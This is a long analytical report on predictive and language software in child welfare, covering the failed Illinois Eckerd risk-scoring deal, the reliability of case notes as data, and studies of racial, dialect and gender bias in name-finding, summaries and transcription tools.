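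The department hired Eckerd without competitive bidding. *DCFS says it's scrapping predictive analytics program* (Miller, 2017) quotes Chicago Tribune reporting that George Sheldon, then the department's director, had worked closely with Eckerd in Florida. The department classed the arrangement as a grant. According to Tribune reporting quoted by Sunshine State News, two inspectors general concluded in July 2017 that this was mismanagement and that the arrangement was really a no-bid contract. By calling it a grant, the department avoided the state's open-bidding rules, and nobody could tell whether a local company would have done the work for less.

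The Illinois Office of Executive Inspector General's *Annual Report 2018* (2018) supports the general finding but does not name Eckerd. It states that DCFS processed three no-bid contracts as grants, and it recommends training the department's purchasing staff on the requirements for grants. The governor's office accepted the findings.

Of the six steps, Illinois skipped the RFP and the scoring panel, the points where an outsider might have asked for error rates. In December 2016, Morisy, a member of the public, requested the software, any RFP and any study of whether the scores were accurate (*Illinois Department of Children and Family Services Eckerd Rapid Safety Feedback*, 2016). The department sent a letter and two redacted contracts, for fiscal years 2016 and 2017, but no accuracy study.

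The Tribune put the price at $375,000, and Associated Press (2017) put it at $366,000. Eckerd had told The Chronicle of Social Change that it could develop the system for a county or state for $150,000 to $200,000. Illinois may have paid for more than the basic work, but without rival bids it had no easy way to judge whether the price was fair.

Eckerd's main selling point was its record in Hillsborough County, Florida. It described its results there as "remarkable" in its submissions to Illinois, and a commission in Los Angeles credited the county with a "100 percent reduction in child fatalities". This is weak evidence because such deaths are rare in any one county. A county that averages two a year will have none in about one year in seven by chance. The figure also does not separate the effect of the scores from that of the coaching, or of anything else Eckerd changed when it took over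 the county's services.

In Illinois, the system gave more than 4,100 children a 90 per cent or greater probability of death or serious injury within two years. It gave 369 of them, all under nine, a probability of 100 per cent. If the scores had been accurate probabilities, at least 3,690 of the 4,100 children would have died or been seriously injured in that time. Either staff misunderstood what the scores meant or the scores were badly wrong. The Tribune reported that the alerts alarmed and overwhelmed caseworkers.

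The department could have found this out before launch by running the model on children reported several years earlier, whose outcomes it already knew, and checking how many of those who scored above 90 had come to serious harm. This test requires only the model's scores, not access to the vendor's code.

Two children under the age of two died after multiple allegations of abuse, and the software had flagged neither. Gizmodo reported that Tribune journalists found several data entry errors in both cases. In December 2017 a new director, Beverly Walker, ended the programme because it "didn't seem to be predicting much".

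Eckerd Connects' *Response to Chicago Tribune story* blames the data. Eckerd said that the department had acknowledged multiple errors in the data it supplied, and that better data would have produced different results. Eckerd may be right about the two deaths. But any tool for this department has to work with files that contain errors. A trial on Illinois data before launch would have revealed those errors and benefited both sides, whoever was at fault.

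Walker's reason for dropping the tool was understandable but not much stronger than the reason for buying it. The two deaths the tool missed don't show how often it was right about other children. Illinois bought the system partly because a county had gone without deaths and dropped it partly because deaths continued. The department had no comparison group in either case.

A later study, *Examining the effects of the Eckerd rapid safety feedback process* (2022), compared children who received the extra review and coaching with children who received the usual service. The model had rated all of them as high risk, and their state used the process everywhere. The process did not help. The odds of severe abuse or neglect within 12 months of the earlier investigation were 1.05 times as high for children who received it. If 10 per cent of the comparison group had suffered severe maltreatment, that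 ratio would mean about 10.4 per cent in the Eckerd group, which is practically no difference.

The study's abstract does not name the state, so the result may not be about Illinois. Children were not assigned at random, and the two groups may have differed in ways the researchers could not measure. The researchers suggest that maltreatment up to a year later may be too distant an outcome for a process meant to improve one investigation. Saxena and colleagues cite a study of the Eckerd process as showing that the algorithm did not reduce later maltreatment. The 2022 result is about the scores and the coaching together. Both groups had high scores, so the comparison does not measure how well the model identified children in danger. The combined result is still more useful to a buyer, since the agency pays for the whole package in the hope that fewer children come to harm.

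### Illinois buys a search tool

After dropping Eckerd, the department wanted to change how it indexed and linked investigations, Associated Press reported, and was considering a change in the law so that it could keep records of unproven allegations. Better links between old files are much of what a search tool offers. Together, the two plans would mean that the department kept more unproven accusations against parents and could find them faster.

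Much less is public about how the department came to buy Augintel. Government Technology's article on the purchase gives no price and doesn't mention whether other vendors competed. It mentions none of the problems that inspectors found with the Eckerd deal, but it doesn't give enough information to rule them out. It describes a more careful launch, with months of preparation, a gradual rollout, and volunteers from the early groups to support colleagues and pass on their feedback.

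Julie Barbosa, the senior DCFS official, first thought the tool was mainly for searching for words within a case. She was "pleasantly surprised" to learn that it could also run queries across the whole system. For a family, a search of one case is quite different from a statewide list of parents whose notes suggest non-engagement. If officials approve a product as a search tool, they should review it again when they learn what else it can do. The department at least limits access, so people in other roles see only what they could already see in the case system.

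The department planned to measure the results only loosely, by tracking use and trends. Trends are hard to interpret in an agency that is also replacing its case system, because any improvement could come from either change. The department could have used the seven-month rollout for a better test at almost no extra cost, by randomly choosing which offices went first and then comparing early and late offices on hours of paperwork or the number of relatives found for each child.

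Augintel is a safer purchase than Eckerd's system in one respect, because a worker can check a search result by opening the note behind it but could not check an Eckerd score of 97. However, Eckerd's alarming scores for thousands of children led to coverage in the Tribune and ended the programme within about two years of the first contract. Missed relatives would not attract that kind of coverage, so Illinois needs a planned test more than it did with Eckerd. Anyone who wants to know what the state agreed to can file a request like Morisy's, which the department answered in about a month.

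## Are case notes a sound record of families?

A search tool can find only what somebody wrote down. Elisco's case for Augintel assumes that most of what an agency needs to know about a family is already in the notes but is hard for staff to find. If the notes are wrong or leave out something important, even a tool that finds every relevant note will mislead its users.

The researchers who have worked most with case notes rely on them to learn what workers did with families but warn against using them to judge the families. *Unpacking Invisible Work Practices, Constraints, and Latent Power Relationships in Child Welfare* (Saxena, Moon and colleagues, 2022), which uses notes for the first purpose, called them "a more credible source of information" than administrative data. In the 2023 paper that warned agencies about the values and costs of language software, three of the same researchers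 advised against using notes to predict maltreatment.

### What workers write down

The 2022 study took place at a Midwestern agency that serves about 900 families. Its guidelines for writing up family visits have four headings. Workers describe how the visit went and what must happen before the family can have less supervision. Under a separate heading, they list any concerns and the plans to resolve them. They also note how receptive the parent is to communicating with the child's carer, and add special points such as no-contact orders. The parent's opinion of the visit has no heading of its own. Software that looks for problems in these notes will find many, partly because workers who follow the guidelines list their concerns.

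The notes were a good source on the workers themselves. Saxena and colleagues reported in 2022 that the notes showed help caseworkers gave beyond their job duties, which earlier researchers had missed when they observed staff at the same agency.

For the 2023 study, Saxena and colleagues read family assessments, safety plans and discharge summaries, but chose notes written by the family preservation team, which helps parents get their children back. These notes were the most detailed because the team meets families regularly throughout a case. The researchers obtained 12,391 notes on 462 families, covering May 2019 to December 2021.

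That choice affects how the families appear. The agency judges the team by how many families it reunites, and the team also runs parenting classes, so its members write a lot about parents' progress. The researchers give this as the main reason parents' strengths are so prominent in their results. An investigator's notes would probably describe the same parents less favorably, and a search of the whole file mixes both kinds of notes.

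### How anchor words guide the model

A topic model finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same documents. The groups are unlabelled, so people read the words and some sample notes to decide what each topic is about. Ordinary topic models mostly find the dominant themes. Saxena and colleagues wanted particular themes, so they used a method that lets researchers attach "anchor words" to a topic in advance, which steers the model towards topics closely tied to those words. With "rent" as an anchor, for example, the topic also included "landlord" and "pay".

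The researchers chose the anchors after reading the notes of 30 families and consulting a published framework of factors that raise or lower the risk of maltreatment.

| Group | Anchor words | One resulting topic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risks | neglect, violent, anger, drug, criminal, behavior | Substance misuse and mental health |
| Protective factors | encourage, receptive, protective, family, support, care | Parents' progress during supervised visits |
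| Systemic factors | rent, job, transport, insurance, medication, resource | Economic resources for a stable household |
| Procedures | attorney, court, consent, appointment, evaluation, voicemail | Barriers to following the plan for the child's permanent home |

The researchers tried models with 4 to 20 topics and anchor strengths from 1 to 6, and kept the one that scored best on a statistical measure of fit, which had 19 topics and an anchor strength of 6. The method's developers advise that a strength above 5 strongly forces the model towards the anchors. It is therefore unsurprising that the model found a topic about drugs and violence, and all five keywords listed for that topic are anchors. The choice of anchors also reflects values. "Receptive" counts as protective, so the model treats a parent who welcomes the worker's advice as safer than one who argues.

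### Risks that pass and burdens the system adds

The researchers also studied how the notes changed over time for families with at least 40 contacts with the agency. They put each family's notes in date order, divided them into ten parts of equal word count, and plotted how prominent each topic was in each part. The topics of risks, systemic problems and procedures rose and fell together. Sudden trouble, such as a partner's violence, came and went, while problems with money and work were more constant. A summary of a single month could therefore make a family look much more or less dangerous than it was over the whole case.

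These curves measure how much workers wrote about a subject, not how serious it was. If a worker stops mentioning a violent partner, the partner may have left, or the worker may have stopped asking about him. Because each part of the notes has the same number of words, one busy week can take up as much of the graph as three quiet months.

The evidence that the system itself burdens families comes mostly from reading the notes behind the topics. One couple missed supervised visits with their son because they were trying to find stable housing, which they thought the judge would require. The caseworker's main concern was getting documents to prove they were using services. In another note, a worker told a family not to speak Spanish during a visit, then explained that an interpreter would be needed. A mother hesitated over a second psychological evaluation for her son because she feared it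 would only lead to more medication.

The researchers don't report how often such cases happened. But someone who saw only a flag could easily mistake the missed visits for lack of interest and the mother's hesitation for a refusal of care.

### Five limits of the notes

Saxena and colleagues list five limits of notes as data for language software. The first is that investigators write down early impressions, when they have little and possibly contradictory information. Their wording can make a single event look like a lasting trait. James Bell Associates' *Language Bias in Child Welfare* (2022) gives the example of a client who tells clinic staff that he doesn't want a drug test. A worker could write exactly that, or that he "avoided" the test, or that he is "noncompliant". Another worker can check the first version with the clinic, but "noncompliant" doesn't refer to any particular event.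 Staff may then copy the word from one document to the next. Summary tools could make this worse because they have to shorten text, and a one-word label is shorter than a description of what happened.

Some agencies have tried to deal with loaded language at the first phone call. James Bell Associates reports that intake workers in California asked callers to replace such words with descriptions. A caller who says a boy is always "filthy" might explain, when asked, that he wore the same torn, dirty jacket for several days.

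The notes also vary in detail, even though the agency has strict documentation standards. When workers drove children to visits, some described the children's mood and others recorded only the logistics. If one child's file mentions crying in the car and another's doesn't, the reason may be that the workers chose to record different things. *Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare* cites a starker example from the scholar Dorothy Roberts, in which one police officer recorded that a home was in fair condition and had food, and another recorded that the same home was dirty and had none.

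The third limit is that workers leave things out to protect themselves. Saxena and colleagues suspect there were others, besides the caseworker who avoided joint visits, whose conduct no colleague wrote down. Researchers cannot count these omissions from the notes alone. Workers also leave things out for more ordinary reasons. In the 2024 study, they noted that they had omitted details for privacy reasons because of a criminal investigation.

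The other two limits are that software strips away context and that a passing event can look like a lasting danger. One note about a housing problem illustrates both. A mother told her caseworker that she thought her home had a rodent infestation and that her landlord was slow to call an exterminator. The caseworker spoke to the landlord to make sure he understood the urgency. According to the researchers, the caseworker then carried out a home safety assessment, which put the new risks permanently on the mother's record.

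If someone reports this family again two years later, a search for unsafe housing will probably find the infestation. A dashboard might show "infestation" under the mother's name without mentioning that she had asked for help or that the landlord was responsible for the delay. The rats may have been gone within a week. The best evidence of this would be a later note that the kitchen was clean, but a search for "infestation" would miss it. Workers tend to describe a problem in specific words and its absence in much vaguer ones, so keyword search is better at finding problems than at finding evidence that they ended.

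The mother may also learn from the assessment that telling her caseworker about the next problem is risky. If she doesn't mention it, the notes will omit it and the family will look safer than it is.

### Can notes predict what happens?

*Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare* used records of 277 families from a Midwestern agency to test whether case notes or standard questionnaires better predicted which children would return to their parents. In one questionnaire, parents rate their own attitudes to parenting. In the other, caseworkers rate matters such as family safety and the child's well-being. Parents and caseworkers normally complete these when a family enters the service and again when it leaves, but many scores were missing.

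The researchers used a topic model to turn each family's notes into 19 numbers, each measuring how prominent one topic was. They then trained 14 models by applying two standard methods to each of seven combinations of notes and scores. They trained each model on 70 per cent of the families and tested it on the rest.

The most accurate model used only the parents' questionnaire and was right for 86.4 per cent of families. A model that predicted a return home for everyone would have been equally accurate, because most children did go home. The questionnaire model identified only 16.7 per cent of the cases in which the child did not return. The best model using notes alone identified 35.7 per cent, but was less accurate overall, at 70.2 per cent. Adding notes to the questionnaires didn't help. Five of the six combined models missed every case in which the child did not return.

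These percentages are based on very few families. The published rates imply that the questionnaire model found 1 of 6 cases and the notes model found 5 of 14. The notes model also wrongly predicted that 16 of the 70 reunited families would stay apart, so it flagged 21 of the 84 families in its test. Picking 21 families at random would have found three or four of the 14, which is hardly any worse.

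The researchers conclude that notes are unsuitable for predicting outcomes. Their results fit that conclusion, but their test put notes at a disadvantage because nineteen topic scores can't show who did what or in which order. "Quit drinking" and "started drinking" look much the same. Field and colleagues kept individual words and reduced the share of removals their model missed, but it also flagged more children who were never removed.

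A larger trial in England was also discouraging. CYP Now's *Machine learning in children's services* (2021) describes how the research centre What Works for Children's Social Care worked with four councils on models of eight outcomes, all to do with whether a case would later escalate. The models missed four out of five children at risk, and six in ten of their warnings were wrong. Adding text from social workers' reports did not reliably improve them, according to Community Care's *'No evidence' machine learning works well in children's social care, study finds*. Jenny Coles, then president of the Association of Directors of Children's Services, pointed out in the association's *Comment* that the study had not asked whether such methods could ever work. Her caveat is reasonable, since the trial predates the language models that vendors now sell. But the burden of proof is on the vendors,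 and they have little research to cite. Burke, Knowles and Ashworth (2026), in *Beware the algorithm*, found only 37 empirical studies of predictive analytics in children's services that met their criteria.

### A language model looks for progress

Moon and colleagues had newer software look for progress on families' plans in case notes, an easier task than prediction. The Canadian agency's plans list activities, such as a father learning to control his anger, and a note counted as progress if it showed any work on one of them. They used a small model, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters (numbers set during training). They divided the cases into four groups by length and chose 25 at random from each.

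The study scored the model against one researcher's reading of the notes. That researcher consulted two colleagues from the agency, but only about ambiguous notes. The study doesn't report how often two caseworkers would have agreed, so it is hard to know how high the model could have scored.

The model's answers matched the researcher's for 80 per cent of notes in the shortest cases and 73 per cent in the two longest groups. Most of the decline came from false alarms. The model wrongly flagged 26.5 per cent of the notes unrelated to the activity in the shortest cases, and 47 per cent in cases lasting roughly 8 to 13 months. It missed about 14 per cent of relevant notes regardless of case length. A manager who relied on it would often think that work on the plan was going ahead when it wasn't.

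Several of the mistakes had mundane causes. "Safety plan" has a specific meaning in social work, but the model counted almost anything about safety as one. It also failed to connect a hospital's acronym with mental health treatment. The researchers had removed names for privacy, so when a plan required something of the father, the model might credit him with what the mother did. A stronger model with a glossary and access to the names would probably avoid many of these mistakes.

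Plans can become outdated, and better software won't fix that. In the longest cases, new problems often displaced the original goals. For example, a parent who was supposed to work on communicating with a child might be put under house arrest and be unable to visit. Caseworkers then write little or nothing about the goal, and a progress tracker could record this as a lack of effort.

The model was more useful for sorting notes by theme. In the longest cases, the researchers saw the notes move away from the plan and towards new concerns about health, drugs or the law. Their agency colleagues suggested that software might one day detect this shift and prompt workers to revisit the goals. That would help families stuck with an old plan. However, the researchers only spot-checked the themes, and the result also depended on labels one of them had made by hand. An agency would need to test whether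 the software could detect the shift on its own.

Other researchers are already building on the method. *The Accuracy Trap* (2026), a study of how algorithms allocate scarce help, uses the same small model to label whether notes record progress. Any errors in those labels will carry over into the study's results.

### What the notes are good enough for

Defenders of search tools can accept most of these criticisms and still argue that forms are a worse record than case notes. *Leveraging AI to Investigate Child Maltreatment Text Narratives* points out that Australia's structured child-protection data lack detail on types of maltreatment, treatment needs and mental health. Defenders can add that a search tool only finds the note, and the worker decides what it means.

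The best evidence for the first part of this reply is *Validation of a Small Language Model for DSM-5 Substance Category Classification* (Perron, Stoll and colleagues, 2026). Administrative databases often have a single yes-or-no field for substance use, if they have one at all. The researchers took investigation summaries that a model had already marked as involving a substance problem, and had it identify which of seven types of substance were involved. The model ran on local machines, so no confidential text was sent off site. A human reviewer checked about 100 positive results for each type. For alcohol, cannabis, opioids, stimulants and sedatives, between 92 and 100 per cent were correct.

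The model did badly with ambiguous words. Only 35 per cent of its results for inhalants were correct, and 56 per cent for hallucinogens. In one case it labelled "acid" as LSD when the summary referred to a chemical used to prepare crack cocaine. The researchers did not measure how often it missed each substance. When they checked 100 summaries for which the model had named no substance, 92 contained only general phrases such as "drug use", so there was no specific substance to identify.

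High precision also depends on what the label means. The researchers instructed the model to mark a substance as "Present" even if the text mentioned only treatment, recovery or someone's concerns. Kayla's mother, who quit drinking in March, would be marked for alcohol if the notes about her got through the first stage. This definition suits a state that wants to know how often alcohol comes up in investigations, as long as everyone remembers it, but it could mislead a caseworker who sees "Alcohol: Present" beside the mother's name. The model also returned the phrases behind each label, and the reviewer judged 90.5 per cent of them valid.

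The software's answers work well for counting things across many records, once the agency has checked a sample by hand. They also work well for finding facts that a worker can confirm outside the notes. If the software finds an aunt's phone number, one call will show whether it is right. Notes are also useful for studying the agency itself, such as how long parents wait for services, but a count of the agency's mistakes will probably be too low because workers leave some out.

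The reply is much weaker when the software gives a conclusion about a parent, such as "non-engaged" or "making progress". The worker can still disagree, but only after reading enough of the file to see what the conclusion left out, and the agency bought the software to avoid that reading. A search with no results is not evidence of absence either. A child may have a grandmother whom no worker recorded, and a file may not mention violence because nobody asked the family about it.

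Everett's standard for the screen, with a source and date for each item, would make it easier for workers to use their judgment. Vendors could also show whether the writer saw the event or heard about it from someone else, and what happened next. A worker who searched for "infestation" would then see the call to the landlord and the next visit to the home.

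## Do the tools make more errors about some groups?

Weak notes can mislead staff about any family, but software may also make more mistakes about some families than others. Field and colleagues looked for such differences between Black and white clients in their county's 3.1 million notes. They found a clear gap in how well programs find names, a mixed result for predicting removals, and no firm result for coreference resolution. They tested general-purpose programs and models they trained themselves. They did not test Augintel or any other vendor's product, which could do better or worse on the same notes.

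### How notes about Black and white families differ

The researchers took each client's race from the county's records. Workers had entered the race they perceived, which may not be the one the client would give. Of the 234,818 clients listed on referrals, the records gave 47.3 per cent as white, 33.7 per cent as Black and 11.1 per cent as unknown. The main comparisons include only white and Black clients, so they can't show whether a program makes more errors with, for example, Vietnamese names. Wrong entries would mix the two groups and probably make a real gap look smaller.

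Neither group consistently had more text. Cases in which most clients were white had about 70 words of notes for each day the case was open, compared with 51 for cases in which most were Black. But referrals were longer for Black families, averaging 1,485 words compared with 1,324 for white families.

Word choice differed more. "Belt", "bus", "shelter" and "housing" were unusually common in notes about Black families, and "heroin", "methadone", "anxiety" and "therapist" in notes about white families. Much of this probably reflects why people reported the families. But notes about Black children also favoured some words over their near-synonyms, such as "whooped" over "spanked" and "informed" over "stated". The researchers read the notes and saw that workers often quote or echo the people they interview, some of whom speak African American English.

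A keyword search for "spanked" would therefore miss more of the notes about Black children. If a manager uses that search to find children who are being hit, Black children are more likely to go without help. A model trained on past decisions could make the opposite mistake and learn to treat the word "whooped" itself as a sign of danger.

### Names that the software misses

To test name-finding, Field and colleagues used the names of clients in the county's records as an answer key. They looked for every note that contained one of these names and checked whether each program had marked the name as a person. They left out clients who appear in the notes only as "M" or "MGM". They found 6.7 million appearances of Black clients' first names and 4.2 million of white clients' first names in the case notes.

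| Program | Black clients' first names missed, per 100 | White clients' first names missed, per 100 | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SpaCy | 38.5 | 27.2 | 11.3 |
| NLTK | 18.3 | 13.3 | 5.0 |
| FlairNLP, trained on OntoNotes | 4.8 | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| FlairNLP, trained on CoNLL | 3.8 | 2.0 | 1.8 |

SpaCy, a popular free program, found 61.5 per cent of Black clients' first names and 72.8 per cent of white clients'. Suppose a court orders a child out of the home, and the old notes mention ten relatives who might take the child in, each once and by first name. At those rates, spaCy would miss about four of them if the family is Black and about three if it is white.

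Relatives who matter often appear in several notes, and a program has to find a name only once. If an aunt appeared in three notes and SpaCy's errors were independent, it would miss her in all three about 6 times in 100 for a Black family and 2 times in 100 for a white one. But the errors are not independent. A difficult name such as "Precious" is usually spelled the same way in every note, so a program that misses it once is more likely to miss it again, and repetition helps least with the most difficult names.

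The choice of program matters far more than the racial gap within any one of them. The best program missed 3.8 of every 100 Black clients' first names, so a Black family in a county that used it would be much better served than a white family in a county that used SpaCy. For full names, the best program's racial gap was 1.7 points: it found 97.2 per cent for Black clients and 98.9 per cent for white clients. It would also be fair to say that it missed Black clients' full names about two and a half times as often. For a worker looking for relatives, the gap in points is more useful because it shows how many more names the program misses per 100.

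The test's answer key included only people already in the county's records, but workers need name-finding mostly for relatives who are not in them. The results would still apply if unlisted relatives have names similar to those of listed ones, which seems likely within a family.

### Linking people to problems

After finding a name, the software must also work out who drinks and who is in treatment. For this the researchers had just 200 hand-annotated notes, and they used 80 of them for the main comparison, 49 about mostly Black families and 31 about mostly white ones. The best system, which was trained on the county's notes, scored 66.8 out of 100 for Black families and 68.2 for white families, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

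The breakdown by type of information is more worrying but no more certain, because the test used only 80 notes. The same system found a slightly larger share of the problems mentioned in notes about Black families than in notes about white families (83.6 per cent, against 81.6) and a slightly smaller share of the treatments and supports (83.9, against 86.1). If the pattern held up in a larger test, a dashboard would tend to show slightly more of Black parents' problems, and slightly less of their efforts to deal with them, than it would for white parents.

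### Adding notes to a risk score

Field and colleagues also tested whether adding words from earlier notes to structured records changes racial gaps in a model that predicts removals. They trained the model on 28,769 child-referral pairs and tested it on another 14,417, of which 4,133 had notes from the previous year. They counted the highest-scoring quarter of the test set as flagged, because the county had used that threshold to require an investigation.

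Across the whole test set, adding the notes made almost no difference. The AUC, the accuracy measure used in the ACLU audit, rose from 0.758 to 0.763. The gap between Black and white children's false positive rates fell from 1.1 points to 0.35. The researchers concluded that adding text did not increase unfairness overall and might reduce it.

The results for children who had notes look quite different.

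| Children with notes | Black | White | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False positive rate, records only | 33.4% | 30.7% | 2.7 points |
| False positive rate, records and notes | 43.6% | 37.4% | 6.2 points |
| Removals missed, records only | 40.6% | 41.5% | −0.9 points |
| Removals missed, records and notes | 28.2% | 32.7% | −4.4 points |

With the notes, the model missed fewer removals and wrongly flagged more children in both groups. Both changes were larger for Black children, so the gap in false positives more than doubled.

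The two sets of results are compatible because the researchers always flagged a quarter of the test set. Adding notes raised the scores of children who had them, which pushed other children below the cut-off. About 33 per cent of the white children in the test had notes, compared with 27 per cent of the Black children. Some flags therefore probably moved from Black children without notes to white children with them, which would narrow the overall gap even though the gap among children with notes widened. If so, the better overall figure is little evidence of whether the model uses notes fairly.

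A defender of the model could argue that the notes were more useful for Black children than for white children, although this argument treats every removal as correct. The published rates imply that the notes helped the model catch about 56 more of the Black children whom the agency later removed, but also added about 144 false flags. For white children, the figures are about 27 and 106. That is 2.6 extra false flags for each extra removal caught among Black children and about 4 among white children. The ratio is lower for Black children mainly because the agency removed a larger share of them.

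The figures for children with notes are the relevant ones for a parent who already has a file. Field and colleagues report these figures and warn readers not to take their result as proof that notes or models are free of bias. They also argue that a focus on racial bias could distract from other risks of putting notes into scores, such as lost privacy and repeated investigation of the same families. That is reasonable, but a gap of 6.2 points is large enough to deserve attention too.

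### Summaries of men's and women's needs

Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, tested whether language models summarise the same care notes differently for men and women. Rickman, of the London School of Economics, used real records from a London council's adult social care department. The notes were short descriptions of older people's needs that social workers wrote between 2010 and 2020.

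Rickman used Llama 3, a language model, to change the gender in each text and keep everything else the same, so that "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith". Rickman dropped any pair that no longer matched sentence by sentence, along with texts about domestic violence or conditions specific to one sex, leaving 617 pairs. Four models then summarised both versions at six maximum lengths, producing 29,616 summaries, or 14,808 matched pairs. Any consistent difference between the male and female summaries had to come from the models.

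Two of the models, BART and T5, dated from 2019 and showed some differences between men and women. Of the two released in 2024, Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant difference on any measure, while Google's Gemma showed the most. Gemma used about 5 per cent more words on physical health for men than for women, and 8 per cent more on mental health. It used "complex" 167 times for men and 105 times for women, often in the phrase "complex medical history". It used "disabled" 19 times, 18 of them to describe men.

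Those averages are modest, but some individual pairs differ a lot. In one, Gemma listed the man's delirium, chest infection and Covid-19, but mentioned only "health complications" after a fall for the woman. In another, it described an 84-year-old man as having a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility, but described the otherwise identical woman as "independent" despite her limitations. A manager deciding which of the two to visit first would probably pick the man.

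Gemma did this mostly by leaving things out. Rickman searched all the summaries for 54 medical terms that were missing from the original texts and found only 18 cases in which a model had invented one. A reviewer who checked each summary for false statements would therefore have passed nearly all of Gemma's. The difference appears only when someone compares summaries of matched texts.

Significance tests can also miss errors that matter. BART's summaries described women as making "unwise" decisions 12 times and men 5 times, a difference that could be due to chance. But one of those sentences appeared in a woman's summary and not in the matching man's, and it could change how a social worker treats her wishes.

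The study did not measure whether anyone received less care, since no social worker made decisions from the summaries. The texts were also at most 500 words long, far shorter than most files. The effects could be different in child protection. Playing down an older woman's illness may leave her without a carer, while playing down a mother's depression may deprive her of support but also protect her from suspicion.

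Google replied that Gemma is now in its third generation, according to Digital Watch's *AI tools risk gender bias in women’s health care*. The newer versions may well have fixed the problem, which is a reason to repeat the test. Rickman published the code so that a council can run it on its own records. In LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women’s health needs in social care* (2025), he points out that his research found problems with one model while more are constantly coming into use.

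### Tests on newer models

*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) is the broadest recent test. It covers 19 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and tests them on labelling text, which is close to what a topic flag does. The companies have since released stronger models, so the exact figures may be out of date.

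In one experiment, each model answered yes-or-no questions about short texts with the same content in standard American English and African American English. All 19 models were more likely to label the African American English version angry, by an average of 15 percentage points, though the difference was statistically significant for only nine. Eighteen were more likely to label it toxic, by an average of 9 points. The largest gap was on whether the text sounded professional, with the models answering yes 77 points less often for the African American English version.

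This is relevant to the wording that Field and colleagues found. If a worker quotes a Black father and a model labels the note for hostility, the label may depend partly on his dialect. The effect is probably weaker than in the experiment, because a case note is mostly the worker's prose with a few quoted phrases. Törnberg also used only 35 pairs of texts, none about child welfare.

A second experiment changed only the first name in short biographies, and the effects were much smaller. Models labeled people with names common among Black Americans aggressive about one percentage point more often than people with names common among white Americans, and self-disciplined six points less often. But they also rated people with Black names as more hireable. Törnberg suggests that developers may have corrected the bias that outsiders check most often and left the rest. An agency that tests a product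 with one well-known question, or only with names, could wrongly conclude that it has little bias.

He also warns that comparing a model's labels with human ones on a small sample is unlikely to reveal these effects. An agency that labels a sample of its notes should therefore add matched pairs, in which only the dialect or the name differs. It should also run each version several times, since a model can give different answers to the same text. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) did this with medical cases, and compared each gap between versions with how much the model's answers varied when the text stayed the same.

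Bias may also depend on how clear the facts are. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected 19,800 answers from 11 models about which emergency calls to prioritise. Differences by religious appearance, gender and race appeared when the seriousness of the incident was ambiguous, and largely disappeared when it was obvious. Case notes contain many ambiguous statements, such as "mother seemed guarded", as well as fairly clear ones, such as "no crib". If the finding carries over to case notes, labels such as non-engagement need more testing than labels for missing furniture.

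*Whose Story Gets Told?* (2026), a study of how models summarise people's accounts of their own lives, found differences by race and gender that larger models did not necessarily remove, and that some may have increased. The summaries tended to emphasise work for Black women and leisure for white women, and they often gave emotionally weighty events too little prominence. A summary of a child's account of home could have the same faults.

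None of these studies tested a product that vendors sell to child welfare agencies. Binti's newer features run on Claude, and Törnberg tested two Claude models, but a vendor's instructions and checks can change what a model does, for better or worse. Vendors could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing results by group, which city buyers have requested but not received. Agencies can also arrange their own tests, as the Dutch benefits agency UWV did when it worked with the *Discrimination by LLMs* (2025) researchers to examine bias in both decisions and summaries.

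### Accents in recorded visits

Transcription tools may also make more errors for some groups, because they have to recognise speech before they can summarise it. Markl, in *Language variation and algorithmic bias*, describes commercial speech recognition as significantly worse for people who speak English as a second language and for speakers of stigmatised British varieties. The problem persists. Serditova and Tang (2026), in *A Sociolinguistic Analysis of Automatic Speech Recognition Bias in Newcastle English*, ran recordings of spontaneous Tyneside speech through a leading commercial system and analysed more than 3,000 errors.

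A social worker who was in the room can correct many of these errors. But corrections take time, so a team whose clients have strong local accents may save less time than the team in the vendor's case study. Errors the worker misses go into the record, where they look like something the client said. A mother who speaks English as a second language may also find it harder to spot a mistake if someone shows her the draft.

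British councils have adopted these tools faster than the tools have been tested. The Ada Lovelace Institute found that nobody was fully assessing or reducing the risks of bias and hallucination, according to Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks to people*. A council could start by recording volunteers with the accents its staff hear most, all reading the same script, and counting the words the tool gets wrong for each volunteer.

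### When an algorithm narrows a gap

People treat families unequally too, so an agency also has to ask whether its decisions would be more equal without the software. The best evidence comes from Allegheny County's screening tool, which scores structured records. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) compared 79,725 referrals from before and after the county introduced the tool in August 2016. Most were allegations of neglect, which screeners can choose whether to investigate.

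Before screeners had the tool, they sent referrals about Black children for investigation 10.9 percentage points more often than referrals about white children. Afterwards, the gap was 3.3 points smaller. Among referrals with the same score, the gap fell by about half from 6.4 points. The gap in removals within three months also fell by about half, or 1.7 points, though the statistical evidence for this drop is weaker.

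Most of the change came from the highest scores, where the high-risk protocol makes an investigation the default. Screeners working alone had investigated high-scoring Black families more often than high-scoring white families. The default narrowed this difference, and the results suggest that it did so largely by increasing investigations of white families. Fewer investigations of Black families therefore seem to explain only part of the narrower overall gap. People who think investigations protect children will see this as progress, but critics who think investigations do harm will see more families harmed, even if the harm is more evenly distributed.

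Rittenhouse and colleagues argue that both Black and white children gained. The share of referrals that screeners turned away but that ended in a removal within six months fell from 3.0 to 2.7 per cent for Black children, and from 1.5 to 1.2 per cent for white children. The share that led to an investigation but no removal in that time also fell slightly for both groups. These measures assume that removals are a good guide to which children were in danger. Among the highest-scoring referrals, investigations without a removal became more common, though some of those families may have received useful help.

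Two of the three researchers disclose that they built the tool and still work with the county on other projects. Their design is careful, and they checked whether the gap was already shrinking before the launch. But the overall screening gap partly returned in later years, although the reduction among high-scoring referrals lasted. The researchers also report that unjustified gaps remained.

These results do not contradict the ACLU audit, which found that the tool labelled a larger share of Black households high risk. The auditors compared the tool's output for two groups, while Rittenhouse and colleagues compared decisions made with the tool to decisions made without it. A tool can flag Black households more often and still leave a smaller racial gap in decisions than screeners produced on their own.

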